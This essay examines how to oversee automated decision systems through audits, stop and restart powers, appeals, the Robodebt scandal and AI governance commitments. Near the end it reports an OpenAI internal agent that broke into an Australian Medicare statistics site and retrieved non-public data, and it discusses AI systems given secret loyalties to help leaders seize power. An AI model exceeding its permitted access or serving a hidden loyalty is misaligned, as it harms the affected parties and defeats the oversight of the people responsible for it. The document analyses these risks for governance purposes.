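Random assignment can help even if there are only four or five firms. The bank can't reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, because it doesn't choose the auditor. It could still offer the firm consulting work, so the regulator would have to forbid that for some years after the audit. In such a small field, the auditors and the people who check them will also know one another.

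Rotation alone does less. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years with the same factory, and auditors still reported false readings on a large scale. If the factory still picks the next auditor, every firm has a reason to be known as lenient. Where auditors need a long time to learn about a client, Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign them for longer than a year. For the bank's software, the regulator might assign a firm at random for three years, with no renewal.

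A regulator that paid for audits from a common fund could set a fee that covers the work. It could raise the money through a levy on every company that uses high-risk software, including those not audited that year. A predictable income might also persuade more people to train as auditors. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat trial themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether an industry would accept such a levy or lobby to cut it.

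Until there are more auditors, the regulator has to ration them. Suppose it has 30 weeks of auditors' time a year for 100 banks. It could carry out ten three-week audits, each with a 70 percent chance of finding a fault, or 30 one-week audits, each with a 30 percent chance. The shorter audits give a better overall chance of finding a fault at a given bank, 9 percent compared with 7 percent. But neither reaches the 10 percent needed to deter the head of lending, even if the auditors report everything they find.

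It makes sense to spend more of that time on banks where a single change, such as a new cut-off score, affects thousands of applicants. The regulator should still audit some of the other banks at random and without notice. If it worked through the 100 banks in a fixed order, ten a year, a bank that had just been audited would know that it wouldn't be audited again during the next nine years.

Paying an auditor with public money doesn't make the auditor independent when the government runs the system. A ministry that wanted Robodebt's debt notices or Poland's job-seeker profiles would have had the same reason as a factory to appoint an agreeable auditor. Poland's Supreme Audit Office was outside the ministry that ran the profiling and was able to say publicly that the system didn't work.

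## Dividing the power to stop or override the system

An auditor can report that a system treats people unfairly, but someone in the organisation still has to stop it or change its decisions. Anyone with that power can also use it to do harm, as the racist admissions officer imagined by Sterz and colleagues does with an override button that a university would have installed as a safeguard. If the university removes the button, nobody can correct the system's errors. A designer therefore has to decide how much of this power any one person should hold, and it helps to know how people use it.

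### How judges in Virginia used their discretion

Some of the best evidence comes from criminal courts, where a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, notes that American states have made these scores advisory, so their effect depends largely on the judge.

In 2002 Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences on their risk of being convicted of another felony within three years. The score was based on age, sex, employment, criminal record and a few other facts. For roughly the quarter with the lowest scores, the court papers recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges responded to this advice.

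Stevenson and Doleac first compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike except for the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so the score influenced judges. They then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. The overall imprisonment rate for these offences stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

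Judges followed the advice selectively. They gave an alternative to 44 percent of the defendants recommended for one and 16 percent of the others. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get one than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among defendants without a recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give black defendants an alternative than white defendants with similar scores.

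Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the judges departed from the score because they noticed signs of danger it missed. They built their own prediction of reoffending and found that the departures didn't follow it. But they built it from recorded facts such as age and past convictions, so the test could not detect anything a judge learned from watching a defendant in court. Prosecutors also influence many sentences through plea deals, so some of these choices weren't the judges' own.

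Judges used the same discretion to spare teenagers and to treat black defendants more harshly, and a ban on departing from the score would have ended both. In simulations that Stevenson and Doleac published in 2024, strictly following the recommendations would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened the sentences of young defendants. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of punishment. Similarly, if a bank officer often overrides refusals of young applicants, the bank has to decide whether she is being fair or reckless before it can call the overrides misuse.

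In a newer study of bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. This suggests giving more discretion to people with a good record, but such a record is hard to establish because nobody sees whether a detained defendant would have reoffended. The bank has the same problem with refused applicants.

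Whether people override a system also depends on the consequences they could face for doing so. Virginia judges said in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. The state had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but average sentences for rape fell after the courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. So a designer who lets people depart from a system in only one direction can't be sure which way the results will move.

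### Who may pause the system and who may restart it

Suppose a loan officer notices that the software has refused every applicant from one town. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have changed a setting. If the head of lending changed it and only she can pause the software, the software will keep running.

Under an asymmetric rule, one person can stop a dangerous process but several have to agree to restart it. The argument for letting one person stop it is that waiting often does much more harm than a needless pause. Suppose a day's pause costs the bank £2,000 in delays and overtime, and a day's wrongful refusals would do £100,000 of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that something is wrong is above 2 percent (£2,000 ÷ £100,000). An officer who sees a 5 percent chance should pause the software, although she would have trouble persuading a colleague to co-sign on that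 basis.

Some of the forty people with a stop button may press it by mistake or out of spite. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one needless pause that year is about 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). But the expected cost is only 40 × 0.01 × £2,000, or £800, which the bank can afford. It should still look into pauses that seem malicious, while making clear that nobody will suffer for an honest false alarm. Otherwise the officer with a 5 percent suspicion will keep quiet.

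Restarting is different because the person in a hurry to do it may have caused the problem. If the head of lending could restart the software alone, she could undo the officer's pause within a minute. The bank could require both her and someone in the risk department to approve the restart and record what they checked. As with any dual approval, this gives little protection if both approvers report to the same manager.

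The officer who paused the software should be able to record an objection to the restart but not block it. Otherwise she could hold up lending for as long as she liked, perhaps to win an unrelated argument. The software also shouldn't restart by itself if the two approvers haven't met by a deadline, because an approver who wants it running could then stay away. It is better to pass the decision to a named deputy.

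### When stopping does harm

But if a needless pause costs £2 million instead of £2,000, the expected cost of letting the same forty people stop the system rises to £800,000 a year.

Stopping a medical device can kill a patient. An insulin pump that stops delivering insulin can make a person with type 1 diabetes dangerously ill within hours. Some automated pumps therefore fall back on a preset rate when the automatic control switches off, so the patient can stop the algorithm and still receive insulin.

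Benefit payments need the same separation. If an agency suspected its software was miscalculating payments and froze them all, some claimants would miss their rent. The agency would usually do less harm by continuing to pay the last amount a person confirmed and suspending new cuts and debt notices. Pausing the debt notices in the Robodebt scheme would have let claimants keep their money, at a temporary cost to the government.

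Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a stop button should bring a system to a safe halt, which often depends on a fallback that people have practised. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The EDPS attributes the crash, which killed all 228 people on board, partly to insufficient training that left the pilots unable to fly the aircraft by hand in those conditions. Similarly, if a bank's officers haven't assessed an application without a ranking for three years, they may all be afraid to press the stop button.

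Stopping only part of a system can reduce the harm of switching it off. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, where switching the tool off could delay a diagnosis. In their example, a radiologist can correct the report on one patient, a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions it has got wrong, and a committee can restrict it to certain groups of patients. This gives each of them only the power their job needs. It also limits what a malicious radiologist can do, although a single false report could still kill someone.

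### Changing one output, or doing nothing

An officer who can change a single ranking should not be able to change later ones by the same act. Some systems let a user mark a warning as "don't show again", which turns the correction of one case into a rule for all of them. If the bank's officer finds that the software has misread a payslip, her override should settle only that application and send the possible fault to whoever maintains the software.

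She also doesn't need the power to replace the software's decision with her own. The bank could let her reject a ranking, which would send the file to a second officer, chosen at random, who decides without seeing the ranking or her opinion of it. An honest officer can still get the error corrected this way, while a bigoted one can delay an applicant he dislikes but can't refuse him. The bank pays for a second review of every rejected ranking, and the applicant waits longer, so this suits mortgages better than overdrafts.

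The rules must also settle what happens if nobody acts. The Polish advisers seldom overrode the job-centre software, and when they did nothing, its result stood. Suppose instead that an agency's software proposes to cut a claimant's benefit, and the cut takes effect only if a caseworker confirms it within two weeks. A caseworker who ignores his queue then costs the agency money, which gives the agency a reason to find out why. If unconfirmed cuts took effect automatically, the caseworker's neglect would cost the claimant money instead.

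But a dishonest caseworker can exploit this default too. He could take a bribe from a fraudulent claimant and leave the file unanswered, and it would look like a backlog. The agency should therefore move unanswered files to another caseworker after the deadline, and check whether the same caseworker's files keep running late.

An override of a setting also needs an end date. If floods hit one region, the head of lending might reasonably lower the cut-off score there for a month. Without an end date, the exception will probably remain after the floods are over and everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Even with an end date, she could renew the exception every month to avoid the approval that a permanent change requires. The bank can prevent this by allowing one renewal and treating the next as a permanent change.

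Pauses are an exception to this, because a pause with an expiry date restarts the system automatically. When that date arrives, the people who are allowed to restart the system should decide whether to do so, and it should stay paused until they approve a restart.

### Limits on what people can command

Aircraft makers disagreed about whether a machine should be able to override a human. Airbus adopted hard automation, in which the flight system can override the pilot's input to prevent an error. In normal operation, an Airbus flight computer prevents a pilot from banking too steeply or pulling up so hard that the aircraft stalls. Boeing preferred soft automation, in which the pilot can override the system.

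Hard limits protect against commands that nobody should ever give, but they do much less against a harmful command that looks ordinary. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, deliberately crashing the aircraft into the French Alps and killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft stayed within the limits on speed and angle until it hit the mountain, and the armoured door meant to keep hijackers out stopped the captain from getting back in.

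Soft automation has failed too. Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down automatically, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Pilots could in principle override MCAS, but according to the EDPS, they hesitated or struggled to do so because Boeing had told them little about it and trained them inadequately.

At the bank, hard limits in the software could prevent any officer from approving a loan above £50,000 alone, charging more than the maximum rate, or refusing an applicant without opening the file. These limits hold whatever the officer intends. But somebody has to write them, and whoever sets the maximum rate has more power than any officer. The limits will also sometimes be wrong. For example, a widow who needs her late husband's account released today may not fit any permitted category, while soft automation would let a sensible officer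 help her.

It is unclear how far Article 14 allows hard automation. This question applies to the bank rather than Airbus, because the Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. During negotiations, the European Parliament proposed an exception to the overseer's power to override, for cases where human interference would increase the risk or make the system perform worse. The final article omits this exception, which counts against a design in which nobody can reverse the machine's decision.

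The article still leaves some room to limit overrides, because it requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. People must be able to reject an output, but the article doesn't require that one person be able to impose any other result. A bank that caps the interest rates its officers can offer, or sends rejected rankings to a second officer, seems to comply as long as somebody with the authority can reverse the result in time. A hard limit on one step, such as a refusal to send money to an account on a sanctions list, is also easier to defend than a limit on the final decision about a person. No court has ruled on any of this, so a deployer that relies on this reading is taking a legal risk.

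### Reasons for overrides and for acceptances

Many organisations let people override a system but ask them to explain why. An explanation gives an auditor something to check against the file.

The duty to explain also makes disagreement more burdensome, which is why Sterz and colleagues warned that it could discourage justified overrides. They consider this effect plausible but don't measure it.

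The Polish advisers, who had to justify every override, fit that warning. Virginia's judges had to give written reasons only for a sentence outside the guideline range. The risk score only widened that range for low-risk defendants, so judges could ignore the recommendation without explaining why, and they did so more than half the time. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Virginia's judges have eight-year terms, considerable prestige and far less to fear from a supervisor than the advisers had.

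The effect can reach supervisors as well. The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A manager with that fear would prefer that staff never override the system, even when they could give those authorities a good explanation.

One remedy is to ask for reasons for some acceptances too. This would also cover a kind of misuse that override reports miss, in which a bigoted officer lets a wrong refusal stand because it suits him. But sampling acceptances does little to even out the effort. Suppose an explanation takes five minutes. If the bank asks for one after every override and after 4 percent of acceptances, explaining takes an officer five minutes per override and an average of 12 seconds per acceptance, so she still has a reason to accept.

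It would work better if the bank hid the ranking on a random sample of files until the officer had recorded her own decision and a reason for it. Disagreeing with the software would then take no more writing than agreeing. The EDPS suggests recording a prior decision in this way for tasks that aren't urgent, mainly to detect automation bias. On the remaining files, one line per override may be enough, with a longer account only if an auditor asks.

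Who reads the explanations matters as much as how long they are. If they go to the manager whose targets are harder to meet when officers slow down, officers will learn not to write any. The bank could send the explanations to the team that investigates faults in the software, which needs them anyway, and let that team refer suspicious patterns to an auditor.

### Appeals by the people affected

A refused applicant has her own reason to look for errors in her file. She also knows things that no reviewer does, such as whether the debt in the record is hers. An appeal lets her start a review that perhaps nobody inside the bank wants, so it can work even if the officer and the manager both favour the software's wrong result.

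Few people appeal, though. In 2018 the inspector general of the US health department reported on Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to older people. Between 2014 and 2016, patients and doctors appealed about 1 percent of denials, and the insurers reversed 75 percent of those that reached a first appeal. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. But an insurer that wrongly denied care to save money would have kept most of the savings.

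An applicant can appeal only if she knows there is something to appeal against. She knows this if she gets a refusal letter, but if she is given an overpriced loan, she may think she got a normal rate. The letter should say that software took part in the decision, how to appeal and by when.

She also needs reasons she can answer. She can respond to "unstable income" by sending in a contract, but "score 612" leaves her with nothing to dispute. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, had this problem when a judge consulted a risk score before sentencing him and the company that produced it kept its method secret. As *Assessing Risk* recounts, Loomis objected that he couldn't find out whether the score relied on improper factors, including his sex. He lost in Wisconsin in 2016, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. For most high-risk uses that significantly affect people, the EU's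 AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

European data protection law also gives people the right to human intervention and to contest a decision, but only if the decision is solely automated. A bank could try to avoid this by having an officer click "approve" on whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

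An appeal that costs £200 is useless to someone who was refused a loan of £500. If appeals are free, some will be hopeless, but the bank can reject those quickly, and a fee mostly deters people without money. Speed matters just as much, because an answer in thirty days doesn't help someone whose house will be sold in ten. Where the harm would be hard to undo, as with an eviction or the end of a benefit, the decision should not take effect until the appeal is over.

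Finally, someone other than the original officer has to decide, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on lending targets. That person should look at the evidence afresh, because someone who sees the same ranking on the same screen may well repeat the mistake in good faith.

Appeals don't expose favours, because the friend whose loan a corrupt officer approved won't complain and the depositors whose money is at risk never hear about it. Appeals also come mostly from people with the time and confidence to write, so a bank that judges harm by the number of appeals will underestimate the harm to everyone else.

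Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily correct the rule behind the decision. In 2022 Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals from users of Facebook and Instagram, considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added it to a list of banned images, and its software then removed every post that matched. Of the 215 people who appealed to Meta, 98 percent got their posts back, but the software kept removing the cartoon from other people's pages until the case reached the Board.

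## Constraining the people who run the organisation

An appeal can reverse one decision, but the people who run the organisation choose whether to change the rule behind it. Suppose the bank's chief executive wants to sell overpriced loans to poor applicants. He appoints the second approver and can replace her. His managers decide what counts as an error, so the errors they plant to test reviewers don't include overpriced loans. He can hire a lenient auditor, order the IT department to delete old logs, and tell two obedient managers to restart the software after an officer has paused it.

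Each of these measures depends on somebody whom the wrongdoer can't reward or punish. A bank employs many such people if the wrongdoer is a loan officer, but it may employ none if the wrongdoer is the chief executive.

Adding more internal checks doesn't solve the problem of constraining the head of an organisation if that person can switch them all off. The checks are still worth having, because getting around them involves more people, some of whom will write things down. Those records can help outsiders investigate years later, as they did with Australia's Robodebt scheme.

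### How Robodebt worked

The staff who passed on Robodebt notices without proper review were carrying out a policy from the top of the Australian government. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on income averaging.

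Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office often had only a total for the year. Income averaging divided this total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half, when she earns nothing, and report all of this correctly. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If $1,000 is enough to end her entitlement, she appears to owe 13 × $500, or $6,500, although she owes nothing. To dispute the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

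The method is reliable only for people with a steady income all year, which many people on benefits don't have. It was also unlawful, because the law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and an average doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight.

The government had a financial reason to use it anyway, because the 2015 budget counted on savings of about $1.7 billion over five years. The department had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes debt notices that went out without human oversight, whereas the EDPS describes staff who were formally responsible for validating them. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the scheme, but at that volume staff could not have checked many notices carefully.

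In total, the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

### The warnings and the outside bodies

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. In early 2015, Human Services told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan might need new legislation. A few weeks later, the proposal for Cabinet said that the plan needed no new legislation, although the method had not changed.

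A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the caveat had disappeared. The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reports that he completely rejected this finding. He maintained that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice.

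Staff also complained. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts at Human Services, wrote to the head of the department to say it was treating people unfairly. Her complaint went to the person who ran the organisation causing the problem, and the scheme continued.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined four checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not": the lawyers involved, the appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017, and the Commission found that the two departments misled him. His April report criticised how Human Services had treated people but didn't conclude that the debts were unlawful, and the government then cited it to defend the scheme. An outside reviewer who sees only what the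 organisation provides can make matters worse, because the organisation can use the review to defend a bad scheme.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal, correctly ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher body whose decisions were public, but Human Services didn't appeal. It accepted the result for each person who had won and went on using the method for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions of this kind, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of them.

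In 2018 a private law firm gave Social Services draft advice that agreed with the view the department's own lawyers had given in 2014. Officials never asked the firm to finalise it.

Two women sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department backed down on each woman's debt after she sued, but the second, Deanna Amato, continued her case. That September the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging was not a sufficient basis for a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and it then agreed to a court order declaring Amato's debt invalid.

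### Which check could have worked earlier

| Check | When | Why it did not stop the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers | Late 2014 | Officials could leave their advice out of the Cabinet proposal |
| Ombudsman | Early 2017 | The departments misled him, and he could only recommend changes |
| Appeals tribunal | March 2017 | Each ruling covered one person, and the department did not appeal |
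| Federal Court | 2019 | Somebody had to sue and refuse to stop when the department backed down |

The lawyers could have prevented all of the harm if the rules had required officials to attach legal advice to any proposal for Cabinet. This would have taken little effort, but officials who wanted the scheme badly enough could have got around the rule by asking for oral advice or phrasing the question to get a different answer.

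The tribunal is the more convincing candidate. Its members didn't work for either department, and one of them reached the right conclusion 32 months before the government gave up the method. But the department should have been required either to appeal against such a ruling or to apply it to everyone in the same position. The option to appeal would protect the department against mistaken rulings.

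Something similar could work for companies. If an independent body finds that a bank's software misread one applicant's income, the bank could be required to search its other files for the same error and report what it finds. Otherwise the bank can treat each successful complaint as a small expense.

Voters didn't stop Robodebt either. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA notes, but the government won re-election in May 2019. The Royal Commission came only after a change of government in 2022. The new government had campaigned on holding it and, unlike its predecessor, had little to fear from the findings. The Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and called the scheme "crude and cruel". It recommended that other bodies investigate some of those involved and named them in a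 sealed chapter, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

### Using AI to seize power

The officials behind Robodebt still needed staff to answer the phones and defend the scheme, and some of those staff objected. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let leaders do without such people. The report is about leaders of AI companies or governments who might use AI to take control of a country.

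Seizing power has always required cooperation from soldiers, officials and others who can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person whose help is essential has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If a plan needs a hundred people, the chance that they all cooperate is about 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance is about 60 percent. Real people don't decide independently, because plotters choose their accomplices and soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer of them the chance to stop it.

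Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone who controls an AI's development could give it a loyalty that its later users don't know about. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, which would give them an advantage over anyone who might resist.

They propose these safeguards:

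- AI developers should set and enforce rules under which their systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including the developer's own leaders.
- Independent experts should check systems for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from tampering with them.
- Developers should share their most powerful capabilities with several parties that can check one another.
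- Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Most of these measures would increase the number of people whose cooperation a plotter needs. For example, if three companies supply the software an army depends on, tampering with one company's product is not enough.

One objection is that this argument is speculative, because it assumes AI that can replace people in most of the relevant work, and nobody has carried out such a coup. The risk also depends on how evenly the technology spreads, since a leader whose opponents have AI of similar quality gains much less than one with a long lead.

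Some of the safeguards create new risks. Giving more people access to dangerous capabilities makes a monopoly less likely but creates more chances for misuse, so the choice of who gets access matters a lot. An AI that refuses improper orders from its owner needs some way to recognise them. It might obstruct an elected government in a real emergency, and it may be harder to correct when it is wrong. Davidson et al. propose that it refuse only a narrow class of actions, but in a constitutional crisis the two sides usually disagree about which of them is acting legally.

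The main difficulty is that a developer's leaders control the training of its systems and could remove the rule that constrains them, so someone outside the company has to be able to confirm that the rule is still there.

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and boards

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

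An evaluator who works inside a company can see systems that the company never releases and ask questions while the people who built them still remember the answers. But if the company can end her contract or stop her from publishing, she has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired by the bank she audits. The arrangement would be much stronger if someone outside the company chose and paid her and she could report to a regulator without the company's permission.

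Employees already have the access that evaluators need, but they can lose a great deal by speaking up. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms after Kelsey Piper reported on them in Vox. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

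California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the Act. It also requires an anonymous channel for internal reports. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem might not have it. Whistleblowing also requires someone who knows about the wrongdoing and is willing to report it, and there may be no such person if a leader can carry out a plan with three colleagues and a lot of AI.

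A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, at least formally. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

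People still disagree about whether the board was right. Either way, it had the legal power to dismiss him but not enough support to make the decision last. It lacked what Sterz and colleagues, writing about a single overseer, call causal power. A board committee that oversees AI safety will have the same weakness if staff and investors have a large financial stake in ignoring it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

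In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

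Anthropic explained that if one developer paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. This is a reasonable argument, and an honest company could well believe it. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both pause, but would rather continue than pause alone. Neither would then want to keep a promise to pause unless the other was also bound to pause.

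But a company that only wanted more revenue could give the same explanation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. The same people also decided when the promise applied and when to withdraw it. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so critics could object.

A developer that pauses alone gives its competitors an advantage. This is an argument against pausing alone, but also for a law that applies to everyone, which would remove that advantage. California's Act does this only in part. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can change the framework as long as they publish the new version and their reasons. A developer that had promised to pause could therefore break the law by ignoring the promise, but it could legally avoid pausing by first removing the promise from its framework.

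### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

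OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

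Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell the government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the breach was accidental and that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

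The company also had a written procedure that allowed for delay. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports that didn't mention the Medicare incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, the framework puts cases that affect a third party on what OpenAI calls a "Slow Track". Waiting to tell the public about a hole in someone's website gives the owner time to fix it before others can use it, but this is not a reason to delay telling the owner.

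For up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. For at least the other 29 days, it knew and didn't tell Australia. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can shorten only the second delay. It could also give a badly motivated company a reason not to look for incidents, so it needs to be combined with a duty to monitor.

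California's Act requires most critical safety incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery. Counting from 12 August, that would have brought the report forward by two weeks. But the Act's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so this one probably wouldn't have qualified. A report under the Act would also have gone to California's emergency services office, not to anyone in Australia.

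The Australian government had no dedicated channel for such reports and left an important message in an inbox that also received hoaxes. A duty to report does little good unless someone is ready to receive the report and act on it.

### Voluntary commitments and binding duties

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee what the auditors find.

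On paper this resembles the arrangements banks use, and it could help a company whose leaders mean well. But the company chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. The accord doesn't specify what auditors must test, and it provides for no penalties or supervising agency. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

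An earlier executive order, from June, also relied on cooperation. It asked developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The companies have since set some dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice when a company fails to act, but there is still no penalty for missing one.

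On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. It plans mandatory reporting of AI security breaches, independent evaluation of advanced models, and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

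None of this is law yet. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no start date. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the government examined its own part in the delay.

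| | Evaluator pledges | White House accord | California's Act | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can drop the duty | The company | The company | State lawmakers | Parliament, once it passes a law |
| Who checks | Evaluators whom the company admits | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | State officials, with help from protected whistleblowers | A new regulator |
| Penalty for a breach | Damage to reputation | Damage to reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Not yet set |
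| Status in December 2026 | Promised in September | First deadline on 31 December | In force | Legislation planned for 2027 |

The main advantage of a binding duty is that the company can't withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. That doesn't guarantee anyone will enforce it, as New York's law on hiring software showed. A fine of $1 million is also small for companies that spend billions on computing. Still, the duty gives an employee or a competitor a specific rule to cite in a complaint.

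A law can encourage companies to report honestly as well as punish them for staying silent. Under the Australian plan, companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's article. This makes sense for accidents, where the regulator mostly needs to learn what happened. Leaders who cause harm on purpose should not get the same protection, because they could do the damage and then shield themselves by reporting it the next day.

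Binding law also relies on the government to enforce it, and a government can itself misuse the system. This happened under Robodebt, when the organisation that would normally enforce the law broke it.

### Who guards the guardians

If a bank needs a regulator because its managers may be corrupt, the regulator may be corrupt too, and so may whoever supervises the regulator. The chain of overseers either goes on forever or ends with someone nobody checks. This regress argument seems to show that no arrangement can work without good people somewhere.

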